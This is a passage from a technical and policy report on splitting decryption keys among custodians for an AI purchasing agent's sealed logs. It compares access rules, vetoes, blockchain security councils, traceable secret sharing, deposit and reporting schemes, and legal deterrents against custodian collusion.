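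If a rule requires approval from m of a group's g members, any g − m + 1 of them can block every opening, even if every custodian outside the group agrees.

A mandatory custodian counts as a group with one member. For example, the rule "the court registry and any three of the other five" gives the registry a veto.

The companies can also give some custodians more shares than others. Suppose the manufacturer holds three shares, five other custodians hold one each, and opening a record takes six. The other five can't open anything without the manufacturer. Unequal shares can therefore create a veto even if the contract doesn't mention one. When the companies test for common control, they should count shares rather than custodians.

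Weights can't do everything that groups can. Take the rule "two of the three public bodies and two of the three private custodians", where the private custodians are the manufacturer, the supplier and the trustee. These two sets can both open a record:

- registry, market regulator, manufacturer, supplier
- registry, data-protection authority, manufacturer, trustee

Swapping the supplier with the data-protection authority leaves the first set with three public bodies and one private custodian, and the second with one public body and three private custodians, so under the rule neither set can open the records. But the swap doesn't change the combined weight of the two sets, so if both reached the required weight before it, at least one must still reach it afterwards. Therefore, no choice of weights can reproduce the rule.

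*The ε-t-Net Problem* (Alon, Jartoux and colleagues, 2020) mentions a similar requirement, in which a cabinet of secret documents should open for a tenth of the scientists on a project, provided that they include a representative of every university involved. A general but clumsy way to build such rules is to split the key separately for each smallest set of people allowed to open the lock. The purchasing rule has nine such sets, and each custodian belongs to six of them, so each would guard six pieces. Splitting the key into two halves enforces the same rule with only one piece per custodian.

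### Building the rule from two halves

The small example with the modulus 13 and the key 7 shows how this works.

1. The dealer picks a random number, say 9, as the public half of the key. The private half is 7 − 9 = −2, which is 11 modulo 13. The halves add up to 20, or 7 modulo 13, and neither half alone says anything about the key.
2. The dealer splits the public half two-of-three with the line 9 + 3x. The registry gets 12, the market regulator 2 and the data-protection authority 5.
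3. The dealer splits the private half two-of-three with the line 11 + 6x. The manufacturer gets 4, the supplier 10 and the trustee 3.
4. To open a record, two public bodies and two private custodians send partial decryptions. From the public pair, the combiner computes C⁹, where C is the record's own random-looking number. From the private pair it computes C¹¹. Multiplying them gives C²⁰, which equals C⁷ and unlocks the record.

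The combiner never sees the key or either half. If all three public bodies conspire with the manufacturer, they know that the public half is 9 and have one point on the private line. They still can't rule out any value for the private half, so they can't rule out any key.

The custodians can also generate the key without a dealer. The members of each group jointly generate their half, and the two groups then combine their public keys into one. Each group has to commit to its public key before it sees the other's. Otherwise the group that goes second could choose a key that cancels the first group's contribution and gives the second group sole control.

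To make one custodian's agreement mandatory, the dealer gives that custodian one half of the key and splits the other half among everyone else. The groups holding the two halves can also overlap. For the rule "any four of six, including at least one in country B", the dealer splits one half among all six custodians so that any four can rebuild it, and gives a full copy of the other half to each of the custodians in country B, the supplier and the trustee.

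### Comparing the rules with four of six

The table again uses a p of 5 percent and a q of 10 percent, and the custodians are independent unless otherwise noted in the row.

| | Any four of six | Any four of six, with at least one in B | Two of three public and two of three private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper opening, all independent | 0.0086% | 0.0081% | 0.0053% |
| Improper opening if the three public bodies act together | 14% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
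| Improper opening if A also compels the manufacturer | Certain | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Failed opening, nobody opposed | 1.6% | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| Failed opening if the manufacturer refuses | 8.1% | 8.1% | 21% |
| The same, if the supplier is the one asking | 5.2% | 5.2% | 13% |

If the custodians are independent, the two-group rule adds little secrecy, but it limits what the public bodies can do together. If all three public bodies cooperate, the four-of-six rule fails when just one of the three private custodians goes wrong (a probability of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%), while the two-group rule fails only when two do. If A can also compel the manufacturer, the four-of-six rule offers no protection, but under the two-group rule A still needs the supplier or the trustee.

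The two-group rule makes failed openings much more common, because two public bodies can block a record, and so can two private custodians. In the steel dispute, the market regulator and the data-protection authority might both stay out, which would keep the record shut even if the manufacturer agreed to open it. If the manufacturer refuses, the supplier and the trustee must both act, which gives the trustee an unintended veto.

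The rule in the middle column looks like the better option. It protects just as well against a state that controls all four custodians in A, and it adds only 0.6 percentage points to the rate of failed openings when nobody objects. When the manufacturer refuses, it adds no failures, because any four of the other five custodians include at least one in B anyway. It is much weaker than the two-group rule if the public bodies collude without the manufacturer, so the choice depends on whether A could give orders to the manufacturer, as a state usually can through its courts.

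Country A can block an opening under either group rule, since it still has four of the six custodians. The revised arrangement, with two custodians in each of A, B and C and a plain threshold of four, prevents this. Adding a minimum of one custodian per country to that arrangement would be a mistake, because any one country could then block every opening by holding back its two custodians. The group condition is for companies that can't move the regulators' shares abroad.

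### Should the manufacturer have a veto?

The manufacturer has a fair argument for a mandatory share, since it loses the most if its price ceilings leak. The share would give it a veto, so it would not have to trust five outsiders to act properly for six years. Without a veto, it might also refuse to keep detailed logs. A company that fears what its logs could reveal can configure its agent to record less, leaving nothing useful to unseal.

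An operator with a veto could keep the record sealed when it is itself under suspicion. Operators with sole control of their records can already delay disclosure, as OpenAI's late notice to the Australian government showed, and a veto would preserve that control even after the key is split.

By these estimates, the veto also appears to protect secrecy less than one might expect. If every opening needs the manufacturer and three of the other five custodians, the chance of an improper opening falls from 0.0086 to 0.0058 percent. The fall is small because someone can steal or extort the manufacturer's share too. The veto helps more if a single event could capture three of the other custodians. With a 1 percent chance of such an event, the veto cuts the risk from 0.15 to 0.056 percent. If a leak costs 880,000 euros, that reduction is worth about 840 euros.

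Against this, suppose again that there is a 10 percent chance of a dispute in which the supplier would lose 400,000 euros without the log. If the manufacturer always refuses, the record can still be opened about 95 percent of the time under a plain threshold of four, but never under the veto. The veto would then cost the supplier about 38,000 euros on average. It is therefore worth having only if the manufacturer would refuse fewer than about 2 percent of proper requests, and a manufacturer that refuses so rarely has little need for a veto.

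This adds up both companies' losses, and the manufacturer may not care much about the supplier's. If the manufacturer will sign only with a veto, the supplier has to decide whether a record it may never see is better than none. The supplier could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a lower burden of proof in any dispute where the manufacturer withholds the log.

### Should the supplier have one?

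The supplier's case for a mandatory share is different, because its own offers and discounts are in the log and its state has no power over the custodians in A. The share would guarantee the supplier that A's regulators and its rival's lawyers can't read its prices without its consent. That could matter a lot to a foreign firm deciding whether to deal with the manufacturer's agent.

If the manufacturer needs the log to show that the sales agent lied about delivery times, a supplier with a veto could suppress evidence against itself in a record that belongs to somebody else. The supplier is also probably the custodian most likely to lose its share, and losing a mandatory share makes every record under the key unreadable. For example, a small supplier could go bankrupt in year four, and its liquidator might throw out the hardware. Requiring "at least one in B" instead gives the supplier much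 of the same protection, with the trustee as a backup.

If both companies had a veto, 19 percent of openings would fail even with everyone willing, because both companies and two of the other four custodians would have to respond. In a dispute, the log would open only if both companies agreed to open it, and they need custodians least when they agree.

### Making refusal expensive

A court can also let a company keep its veto but punish improper use of it. The court might fine the company daily until it supplies its partial decryption, or draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the withheld record would have supported the other side. With an adverse inference, the supplier can win even if nobody ever opens the log.

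Suppose the log shows that the manufacturer did authorise the large steel order, and the supplier can't prove its 400,000-euro claim any other way. Opening the log costs the manufacturer 400,000 euros. If it refuses and there is a 70 percent chance that the judge draws the inference, it expects to lose 280,000 euros. It will refuse unless refusal also carries a penalty of more than 120,000 euros.

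Now suppose the log would clear the manufacturer but also reveal its price ceilings to the supplier, which would cost the manufacturer 880,000 euros. With a penalty of 120,000 euros, the expected cost of refusing is only 400,000 euros, so an innocent manufacturer would refuse too, and the judge would punish it for protecting its secrets.

The remedy works much better if the court first makes opening the log less costly. The court could have a neutral expert read only the log of the disputed order and report only the spending limit set in the prompt. If that brings the cost of disclosure well below 400,000 euros, an innocent manufacturer will open the log, and a refusal becomes real evidence that the manufacturer has something to hide.

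Penalties have other limits. A court in B may struggle to collect a fine from a company in A, and a judge may accept that a lost share was an accident. An inference also binds only the parties to the case, so it can't help an employee or a rival supplier whose data the agent misused. If a neutral trustee refuses to provide its share, punishing the manufacturer would be unfair. Sanctions are therefore useful alongside a rule that gives no one a veto, but they are a poor reason to grant a veto.

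### How blockchain councils handle the same problem

Rollups have operated under rules of this kind for several years. A malicious security council could replace a rollup's software and steal users' money. L2BEAT, a research group that rates rollups, requires certain safeguards before it moves a rollup from stage 0 to stage 1, the levels Buterin compares.

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* requires at least eight participants and approval by at least 75 percent of them. It also calls for diverse participants, ideally from different companies and jurisdictions. If one entity holds several keys, L2BEAT counts them as one and works out the smallest number of entities that can reach the threshold. In the nine-custodian arrangement where the court registry controls four shares and any five can open a record, that number is two, the registry and one other entity.

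The documentation for Base, a rollup run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lists a further stage 1 requirement that a group large enough to block a decision must be outside the main operator. This is equivalent to the first condition of the common-control test, because an operator can't reach the threshold alone if outsiders can block it. The requirement doesn't cover the second condition, that the operator shouldn't be able to block others. If three of eight seats are enough to block, an operator could control five seats and meet the requirement while still being able to block the others.

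The number of approvals a rule requires can obscure an operator's veto, as it does at Base. According to Base's documentation, an upgrade needs approval from nine of 12 entities, which are Coinbase and the 11 members of Base's council. But according to L2BEAT's *Base Chain*, it needs approval from both Coinbase and eight of the 11 council members. Coinbase can therefore block an upgrade that all 11 members support, whereas under a true nine-of-12 rule, any nine of them could approve it without Coinbase.

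Four council members can still block Coinbase, so Base meets the outside-group requirement, but the outsiders are not very independent of Coinbase. Five of the six organisations on the council build on Base, and two of its individual members formerly worked for Coinbase or contributed to Base. If fewer than eight members are available, upgrades stall, and there is no fallback.

Such vetoes are common. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) reports that Optimism's 10-of-13 council and the Optimism Foundation must both approve an upgrade, as must Celo's 6-of-8 council and the company cLabs. Arbitrum is an exception. Token holders elect its 12 council members, and any nine of them can make an emergency upgrade without the operator.

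### When a higher threshold makes bribery cheaper

A higher threshold does not always make a council harder to corrupt. L2BEAT's *Stages update* gives an example from Optimism, as the system worked in early 2025. The Optimism Foundation could switch off the public checks on the rollup's accounts and submit the accounts itself. The council was supposed to reverse any false submission within seven days, but this required ten of its 13 members, so any four could block a reversal by refusing to act.

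To steal the money, the foundation would have had to switch off the checks, bribe four council members to do nothing, submit false accounts and wait a week. The other nine members could not have stopped it. If the council had needed all 13 members to act, one bribe would have been enough. L2BEAT doesn't claim that the foundation planned this. It argues that a high threshold protects users from harmful action by the council but leaves them exposed when they need the council to step in.

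In the steel dispute, inaction does the harm, and the manufacturer would pay up to 400,000 euros to keep the log shut. It needs enough of the four neutral custodians to stay silent:

| Threshold out of six | Neutral custodians the manufacturer must bribe | Most it could offer each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 133,000 euros |
| 4 | 2 | 200,000 euros |
| 5 | 1 | 400,000 euros |
| 6 | 0 | No bribe needed |

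Custodians may also find it easier to accept a bribe to stay silent than one to unseal records improperly. In its review of councils, L2BEAT notes that a vote can be traced to the member who cast it, but a missing vote could mean either opposition or absence. The custodians' agreement should therefore require anyone who refuses to sign a refusal with reasons by a fixed date, and should treat silence as a breach. A bribed custodian would then at least have to put a false reason in writing.

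### From approving upgrades to unsealing records

The methods for counting power carry over well. The companies should count entities instead of keys, check both who can open the records and who can block opening, and read the technical access rule instead of the brochure's summary. They should also make sure the manufacturer can't dismiss the custodians on its own. The team behind the Scroll rollup dissolved the rollup's council on its own, and L2BEAT argues that such a change should have gone to a vote, with a delay of at least 30 days.

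The 75 percent threshold is less useful here. L2BEAT chose it to leave at least half of the power with the proof system, which keeps running if the council deadlocks. The custodians have no such backup. With six custodians, 75 percent would also mean a threshold of five, which fails 11 percent of the time even when nobody objects.

Base's users can also tolerate Coinbase's veto more easily than a supplier could tolerate the manufacturer's. A blocked upgrade leaves the existing software running, and L2BEAT finds that Base's users can withdraw their money even if the operators turn malicious and the council disappears. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* had proposed a general requirement that users stay safe even if a council is permanently inactive. For sealed records, the nearest substitute for this safeguard is an adverse inference, which gives the supplier some protection if the log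 never opens.

Some rollups also have a good alternative to a permanent veto. An operator can pause withdrawals quickly in an emergency, but the pause expires by itself. L2BEAT's *Stages edge cases* explains that there must also be a cooldown period, because an operator that can renew the pause immediately can keep it going forever. In the software that Optimism and Base share, a pause lasted three months, and an operator could extend it to six by using a global pause and a local one back to back.

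The manufacturer could have a similar right to object once per request, which would delay the opening for 14 days while an arbitration panel considers the objection. Unless the panel upholds it within that time, the custodians open the record. The supplier should have the same right when the manufacturer is asking. This gives each company time to argue that a request is too broad, without letting it keep the record sealed on its own. Buterin suggests a similar rule for security councils, in which any single member could delay withdrawals by a week or two to give the others time to respond to a bug. A custodian that suspects a forged court order could also use such a delay.

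However, a split key can't enforce a delay the way a blockchain can. Four colluding custodians can ignore an objection and open the record in private, so the 14-day rule restrains only custodians who intend to keep their agreement.

The same difference rules out a fallback that would let any three custodians open a record if four hadn't responded within a month. The companies might want such a rule, and ZK Nation's *Schedule 3* contains a similar one. If ZKsync's council is unwilling or unable to approve an ordinary proposal, the Guardians can approve it instead, and it takes effect after a 30-day review period. But the three custodians would need working shares of a three-of-six key from the start, and the mathematics couldn't enforce the month's wait. The chance of an improper opening would immediately rise from 0.0086 percent to 0.22 percent.

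Even on a blockchain, a second route with a lower threshold can undo the protection of the first. Arbitrum's council used to need nine of its 12 members to approve an immediate upgrade, but only seven of the same 12 to approve a slower one. Nine members were supposed to be able to stop a malicious upgrade approved by seven, but once seven had agreed, only five were left to object. Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024) concluded that the real threshold was seven, and token holders voted to raise the slower route's threshold to nine.

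## Making secret collusion costly for custodians

An access rule determines how many custodians have to collude, but it doesn't deter them from colluding. Four custodians who open a record in private leave no trace, so they can take a bribe with little risk. *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same weakness in escrow services for uses such as auctions and #MeToo allegations.

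A buyer could solicit all the custodians at once. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical buyer who advertises on the internet, offering 100 dollars to every company that stores a share. Each seller submits its share in disguised form, and the buyer's program recovers the secret once enough shares have arrived. A company can reason that selling does no harm if nobody else sells, and that if enough others sell, the secret will be recovered anyway and refusing only means missing out on 100 dollars.

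An open offer of this kind reaches all six custodians at once and could make each more likely to join an improper opening.

### Tracing a decryption tool to its makers

Suppose the registry, the two regulators and the trustee build a program that opens any of the manufacturer's sealed records, and sell it to the supplier. If they are careful, nothing in the program points to them. Boneh and colleagues assume a whistleblower eventually hands such a program to an investigator. Because the makers may have scrambled the code, they want the investigator to be able to identify at least one maker just by running the program.

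They start from traitor tracing, a method for finding subscribers who leak the keys to encrypted broadcasts. In one version, each subscriber's key consists of many numbered pieces. Each piece has a left and a right version, and each subscriber gets a different pattern of versions. A genuine broadcast works with either version. To trace a pirated decoder built from leaked keys, the investigator sends it test messages in which, for example, the left version of piece 17 doesn't work. If the decoder fails, its makers had the left version of that piece. Testing every piece reveals the decoder's pattern. If several subscribers pooled their keys, that pattern may not exactly match any one subscriber's. The subscribers' patterns are therefore taken from a "fingerprinting code", which is designed so that a mixed pattern can still be traced to at least one contributor.

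With a split key, any four custodians must be able to open a genuine record together, whichever versions they hold. Boneh and colleagues devised a form of encryption that allows this. Its key shares are long but its ciphertexts are short, which suits a log with thousands of entries a day and only six custodians.

Because the supplier has a share of its own, three custodians could also sell it a tool that opens a record once it receives one more partial decryption. Boneh and colleagues' method can trace such a tool if it works whenever it gets enough partial decryptions. But the makers can restrict it to accept only the exact number missing, and only from custodians outside their group. With many custodians, an investigator would then almost never find a combination that works. The remaining option is to name a suspected group and run a test that confirms whether it made the tool. With six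 custodians this is only a small setback, because there are 41 possible groups of three or fewer and the investigator could test them all.

A tool that accepts only the supplier's own partial decryption is a bigger problem, and in the purchasing case it is probably the one the supplier would buy. Boneh and colleagues exclude tools that work with only a few specific sets of custodians, because neither tracing nor confirmation is possible for them.

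### Selling a service instead of a tool

Instead of handing anything over, the colluders can run an anonymous service that decrypts sealed records for buyers. Tracing often relies on sending malformed ciphertexts, and the people running the service can shut it down as soon as they receive one. A program without memory would treat the next test message as if it were the first. For the related problem of secret sharing, Farràs and Guiot (2026) prove an impossibility result for tracing when the program remembers earlier queries, in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*.

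Boneh and colleagues argue that a buyer may not want a decryption service, because the sellers would see the contents first and could use them and cut the buyer off. This is plausible for pending blockchain trades, where whoever reads a trade first can profit from it, but much less so for steel prices. A notary has no use for the manufacturer's price ceiling, and the supplier may want only the records of one negotiation, which four custodians could send it once. Tracing is therefore a better deterrent against selling the whole archive than against selling a single record.

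Goyal and colleagues propose traceable secret sharing to counter the advertisement. If a buyer's program can extract anything about the secret from the shares it has collected, an investigator has a reasonable chance of naming a seller and producing evidence for a court. The scheme also protects an honest custodian from a false accusation, even if the person who dealt the shares conspires with everyone else. In the purchasing case, this protection would stop a manufacturer that dealt the shares from framing the trustee. It requires that the dealer never learn the shares, because otherwise the dealer could fabricate a leak.

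The construction needs a threshold of at least four, so it would work for four of six but not for a threshold of three. One extension identifies at least t − 1 of the sellers, where t is the threshold, so it would identify at least three under the 4-of-6 rule. The investigator needs both the buyer's program and the disguised shares, which might become available if the police arrest the buyer or the buyer resells them.

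Later schemes require less of the investigator. In the model from *Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024), the investigator only needs to be able to run the program. Farràs and Guiot (2025) extend that model from plain thresholds to general access rules, which would include "any four of six, with at least one in B". *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) gives a construction that relies only on one-way functions, among the weakest assumptions in cryptography.

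### Deposits and a reward for reporting

Tracing begins only once someone has handed over the evidence. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) proposes paying colluders to hand it over. Each custodian pays a deposit, Δ, into an escrow, which can be a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules). Any custodian that can prove collusion may report it. The escrow then pays the reporter tΔ, and all the custodians lose their deposits, including those who took no part. The escrow destroys whatever is left over. A custodian that makes a false report loses its deposit.

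Yakira and colleagues define t as one fewer than the number of shares needed, so t is 3 under the 4-of-6 rule. The reporter receives three deposits and loses its own, for a net gain of 2Δ. The escrow destroys the other three deposits.

Let R be the total value of the records to the colluders. If everything the manufacturer lost through a leak became their gain, R would be 880,000 euros, or 220,000 for each of four colluders. With deposits of 900,000 euros, a colluding custodian faces these payoffs:

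| | Another colluder also reports | No other colluder reports |
|---|---|---|
| It reports | Even chance of gaining 1,800,000 or losing 900,000 | Gains 1,800,000 |
| It stays silent | Loses 900,000 | Gains 220,000 |

Reporting is better in both columns. All four colluders can see this, so each expects the others to report and none has a reason to join. This is the prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of a situation where each party does better by betraying the other.

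The payoffs are calculated on the assumption that a report cancels the colluders' gain, as it would in a lottery whose organisers can void the draw. But a custodian that has read a price ceiling still knows it after a report. Counting the value of that knowledge adds the same amount to every outcome where it was left out, so reporting remains the better choice.

Some parties may control several custodians or offer one another side payments. To cover them, Yakira and colleagues require

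R < (t − 1)Δ/2.

If this holds, collusion between two parties can be profitable only if each has invested at least (t + 1)Δ/2, which is two deposits under the 4-of-6 rule. The guarantee therefore does not cover two parties that each control two custodians. In the revised arrangement, with two custodians in each of three countries, any two of the governments could have that much control.

Converted to the report's thresholds for six custodians, the condition gives these minimum deposits:

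| Threshold out of six | Their t | Each deposit must exceed | If R is 880,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | No deposit is enough | – |
| 3 | 2 | 2R | 1,760,000 |
| 4 | 3 | R | 880,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 2R/3 | 587,000 |
| 6 | 5 | R/2 | 440,000 |

A higher threshold lowers the deposit because the reward grows with the number of colluders. But with only six custodians, the deposits are still very large compared with what they protect. In Yakira and colleagues' lottery example, each of 250 participants deposits 10,000, or 1 percent of the million in ticket sales being protected. In the purchasing case, each custodian must deposit 100 percent of the value protected.

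If the six custodians really are separate and can't make side payments, the deposit can be much smaller. Reporting then pays as long as 2Δ is more than a quarter of R, so a deposit just above 110,000 euros would be enough.

### Do deposits suit the purchasing records?

Six deposits of 880,000 euros total 5.28 million. If tying up this money costs 3 percent a year more than the escrow pays in interest, the cost over six years is about 950,000 euros, which is more than the records are worth to the colluders. Deposits of 110,000 euros would cost about 119,000 over the same period, and would be worthwhile only if they lowered the chance of an improper opening by more than 13 percentage points. But the earlier estimate of that chance with a four-of-six threshold was only 0.15 percent, even with a 1 percent chance of a shared event, so the expected loss is about 1,300 euros.

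Honest custodians also bear a risk they can't control. The evidence shows that someone colluded but not who, so the escrow has to penalize every custodian. Yakira and colleagues deliberately don't accept a single custodian's share as proof against that custodian, because colluders can reconstruct an honest custodian's share and use it to frame them. A trustee would have to risk 880,000 euros on the behaviour of five others, two of whom may face each other in court.

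The registry and the regulators may have no legal power to risk public money on a deposit. Even if they did, taxpayers, not the clerk who took the bribe, would lose it. The revised arrangement reduces this problem because the registry is its only public body. But deposits would not deter a state that compels its custodians to act, because it can reimburse them and forbid them to report.

Reporting collusion can also expose the records. In Yakira and colleagues' example, the proof of collusion is the secret key itself, which the escrow checks against the public key. If the escrow is a smart contract on a public blockchain, anyone can read the report and obtain the key. A custodian that reported the leak of a single negotiation would then let anyone read six years of the manufacturer's records. A private arbitrator could examine the key instead, or the reporter could use a zero-knowledge proof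 to show that it knows the key without revealing it.

Neither solution helps if the colluders never rebuild the key. Threshold decryption lets them open a record without the full key, so they have no rebuilt key to report as proof. The escrow can't accept the record's text as proof instead, because the manufacturer has always known the text and could use it to report collusion that never happened and collect the reward.

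Yakira and colleagues also use the deposits to discourage failed openings. If too few custodians cooperate when they should, the escrow destroys all the deposits, so anyone who wants to block an opening must compensate n − t custodians, or three in the purchasing case. This works for a lottery draw, where the participants know exactly when to act, but custodians must judge whether a request to unseal a log is proper. A data-protection authority with 880,000 euros at stake might approve a request it considers improper, so a penalty for refusing could encourage the openings that the deposits are meant to prevent.

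### Making collusion produce its own evidence

Custodians can also collude without exchanging their shares, by using secure multiparty computation. Goyal and colleagues leave such joint protocols to future work, while Dziembowski and colleagues focus mainly on them. Their scheme, secret sharing with snitching, is meant to give at least one colluder proof that another colluded, however they collude.

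Having the dealer sign every share does not reliably expose secret collusion. One custodian's signed share found with another is proof of a leak, but colluders can remove the signatures before they exchange shares, or use a joint computation in which nobody receives another's share.

Dziembowski and colleagues instead make the secret slow to compute jointly. Recovering it takes a very large number of hashes that depend on the shares. An ordinary computer calculates hashes quickly, but a joint computation is orders of magnitude slower because common hash functions have no algebraic structure that would allow a shortcut. They assume that colluders can't compute so many hashes jointly in the time they have, so one colluder must do the work on its own machine. The list of inputs it hashed is the proof that others took part.

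The scheme guarantees that if colluders learn anything about the secret, at least one of them can prove that another took part. It also guarantees that nobody can frame an honest custodian, even if the dealer and all the other custodians conspire. Like deposits, the scheme deters collusion only if the colluders don't fully trust one another, so it wouldn't deter a single company that controls four custodians.

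The honest custodians have to compute some hashes jointly when they set up the shares. If the threshold is below n, the number of custodians, they need n² joint hashes multiplied by a security parameter. With the parameter at 128, a common choice, six custodians need 4,608 joint hashes. This is manageable for a single key but not for a separate secret for each record, because a log with 1,000 entries a day would need about 4.6 million joint hashes daily.

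The scheme is meant for information that stays hidden for a while and then becomes public, such as a sealed bid. Once the custodians have lawfully recovered a secret, proof that someone else recovered it is no longer evidence of collusion. The purchasing case would therefore need something like separate secrets. The companies could use a new key every quarter, or 24 keys over six years, but a court order for one disputed purchase would then reveal the key to all of that quarter's records.

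Dziembowski and colleagues also concede that colluders can influence who gets the proof by sending all their data to one leader, who is then the only one able to report the others. The obvious leader in the purchasing case is the supplier, because it wants the prices. The other three would still take a risk, since the supplier could read the log and then report them for a reward. But a report would also reveal that the supplier had spied on its customer, so the supplier would probably stay silent unless it could report anonymously.

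A stronger version by Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) removes two of the weaknesses. It remains secure even if the colluders use a trusted third party, such as a smart contract. Honest custodians also no longer have to compute hashes jointly, so the scheme works with any hash function, even one unsuited to joint computation.

### Colluders who bind one another

All these rewards assume that a colluder is free to report. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In what the paper calls "smart collusion", the colluders put money into their own contract before they open anything, and the contract destroys the money if anyone reports them. They can always design this contract around the custodians' official agreement, because that agreement has to be public before they meet.

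In the earlier example, a colluder gained 1,800,000 euros by reporting. If each of the four first puts 1,800,000 euros into the secret contract, reporting no longer pays. Yakira and colleagues anticipated such side contracts but did not rule them out, and instead counted the extra money as part of what the colluders must invest.

Kelkar and colleagues prove that no reward scheme can rule out secret collusion. Whatever amount D each of n participants deposits, the budget for rewards is at most nD, so a reporter who loses its own deposit gains at most (n − 1)D. A secret contract that takes this much from each colluder removes the incentive to report. The result holds even if the evidence identifies every colluder. It also holds if reports are anonymous, since the contract can punish all the colluders when any report appears.

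Kelkar and colleagues also discuss 2025 work on secret sharing by Gong and others, which specifies how large the rewards for reporting should be. They accept that rewards can deter rational colluders who have no way to bind one another, but show that a retaliation contract defeats that protection too. They note that the strong snitching scheme covers only one form of retaliation.

Retaliation can still be made expensive. In their own scheme, the deposit is slightly more than V + γ, where V is each colluder's gain from the secret and γ is an amount the designer chooses. If exactly one report arrives, the reporter receives the colluders' deposits. If two or more arrive, the escrow destroys everything, so colluders can't all report and share the proceeds.

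With four colluders and R at 880,000 euros, V is 220,000 euros. If γ is 100,000 euros, each custodian deposits about 320,000 euros. The reporter receives four deposits and loses one, for a net gain of 960,000 euros. Threats alone would stop reports only if the secret contract held 960,000 euros from each possible reporter.

The colluders can get around the scheme more cheaply by agreeing that one of them will report and compensate the others. Each of the other three has gained 220,000 euros from the records and lost a deposit of 320,000, so it needs 100,000 to break even. The reporter must put the total of 300,000 euros into the secret contract in advance, because otherwise it could keep the whole reward. In general, the scheme withstands any secret contract that collects up to (t − 1)γ from each colluder, where t is now the full number of shares needed.

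This is good protection for large groups. Kelkar and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 colluders, an extra deposit of 1,000 dollars each forces them to put up about a million dollars each. But with four colluders, an extra 100,000 euros each forces them to put up only 300,000 euros each. Six deposits of 320,000 euros would also cost about 346,000 euros over six years at the interest rate assumed earlier.

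They reach a more hopeful result for permanent services whose customers come and go. The service's operators leave their deposits in place indefinitely, as a cost of doing business. A customer who secretly bought an improper service could report it at any time, so the operators could keep the customer from reporting it only by holding its money forever, and few customers would agree to that. The purchasing records are less well protected because they expire, so an outside buyer, such as a rival steel company, would have to lock up its money for at most six years.

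In the purchasing case, these schemes are harder for both designers and colluders to use. Designers have to estimate V before they can set a deposit. Kelkar and colleagues say this is possible for custodial wallets, which hold a known amount of money, but nobody knows in advance what an agent will write in its log. Colluders need cash, but a court registry can't quietly move 300,000 euros of public money into a secret contract, and a bribed clerk may not have that much.

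Kelkar and colleagues also mention recent threshold decryption schemes in which, if colluders improperly decrypt even one ciphertext, at least one of them ends up with a proof of the collusion. Such a scheme would suit the purchasing records better than one that detects only a rebuilt key, although the colluders could still bind whoever holds the proof.

### Liability, discipline and protection for whistleblowers

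Threshold traitor tracing, traceable secret sharing and snitching schemes appear to exist only in research papers. The closest technique in practical use is traitor tracing for broadcasts, which Goyal and colleagues describe as widely deployed. Blockchains use deposits too, but mainly against misconduct that others can see. Ethereum, for example, penalises participants for signing contradictory statements, which is much easier to prove than four people secretly reading a file.

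In many countries, competition authorities spare the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess from punishment, which creates much the same dilemma as a reporting reward. Dziembowski and colleagues compare their scheme to penalties for price-fixing, and their snitch to a criminal who testifies against accomplices.

Legal penalties can be far larger than any practical deposit. Suppose that losing the right to practise would cost a notary 2 million euros in future income. An equal share of the colluders' gain is 220,000 euros, so the notary should refuse if the chance of being caught and struck off is above 11 percent. This penalty ties up no money, and a disciplinary body can punish the notary without touching the other custodians' deposits. A colleague might give that body enough evidence to act by passing on a suspicious email, which a smart contract could not use.

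The weak point in deterring collusion is the chance of getting caught, which depends mostly on whether people report it. If eight employees of the colluding custodians learn of an improper opening in the first year, and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does so within six years is 21 percent. If better protection for employees who report raises the yearly chance to 2 percent, the six-year chance rises to 62 percent. These rates are invented, and an accusation doesn't always lead to a conviction, but the example shows why protecting employees could deter collusion more than increasing an already severe penalty.

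The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive forbids employers to retaliate against staff who report breaches in areas such as competition and data protection, and it treats a report that meets its conditions as lawful even if it reveals trade secrets. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, so it would cover the registry's clerk but wouldn't excuse the registry. The directive doesn't require anyone to pay whistleblowers, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in larger cases.

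Legal deterrents also do better against smart collusion. Courts won't enforce a contract to conceal a crime, so colluders need a smart contract or intimidation to keep one another quiet, and intimidating a witness is a crime in most countries. If a clerk talks, a smart contract can destroy the clerk's money, but prosecutors can still pursue the other colluders.

The law does not deter all six custodians equally. Even where a public body is immune from claims for damages, its staff can go to prison for taking bribes. A judgment against a small supplier may be worthless if the firm has no assets. A custodian that opens a record under a valid order from its own state has usually committed no offence there, even if obeying the order breaks the custodians' agreement.

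For the purchasing records, the companies could write the most useful part of the deposit schemes into an ordinary contract. Each private custodian would owe a fixed sum if an arbitration panel found that it had taken part in an improper opening. The first to report with evidence would owe nothing and would receive part of what the others paid. It would report to the panel in confidence, so it could hand over a key or a decrypted record without publishing it. No custodian would have to lock up money for six years.

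The contract should also forbid custodians from punishing employees who go directly to the panel. A clerk may know that an opening took place but have no cryptographic proof of it.

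## Appointing custodians and checking that they can perform

Penalties and rewards may deter a custodian from selling a record, but they don't make it answer its post or notice a forged court order. Over six years, an honest custodian can lose its share, miss a deadline or release a partial decryption for the wrong record. The two companies can reduce these risks by setting detailed terms of appointment and using rehearsals to check whether the custodians can meet them.

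### Terms for the trustee

Seal, a threshold encryption service on the Sui blockchain, lets developers choose how many independent key servers must cooperate before a user can read encrypted data. Because anyone can run a key server, Sui's *Security best practices and risk mitigations* advises developers to pick operators they trust and, if possible, to sign contracts with them covering availability, incident response and continuity of service. Developers should also find out who runs the equipment each server relies on.

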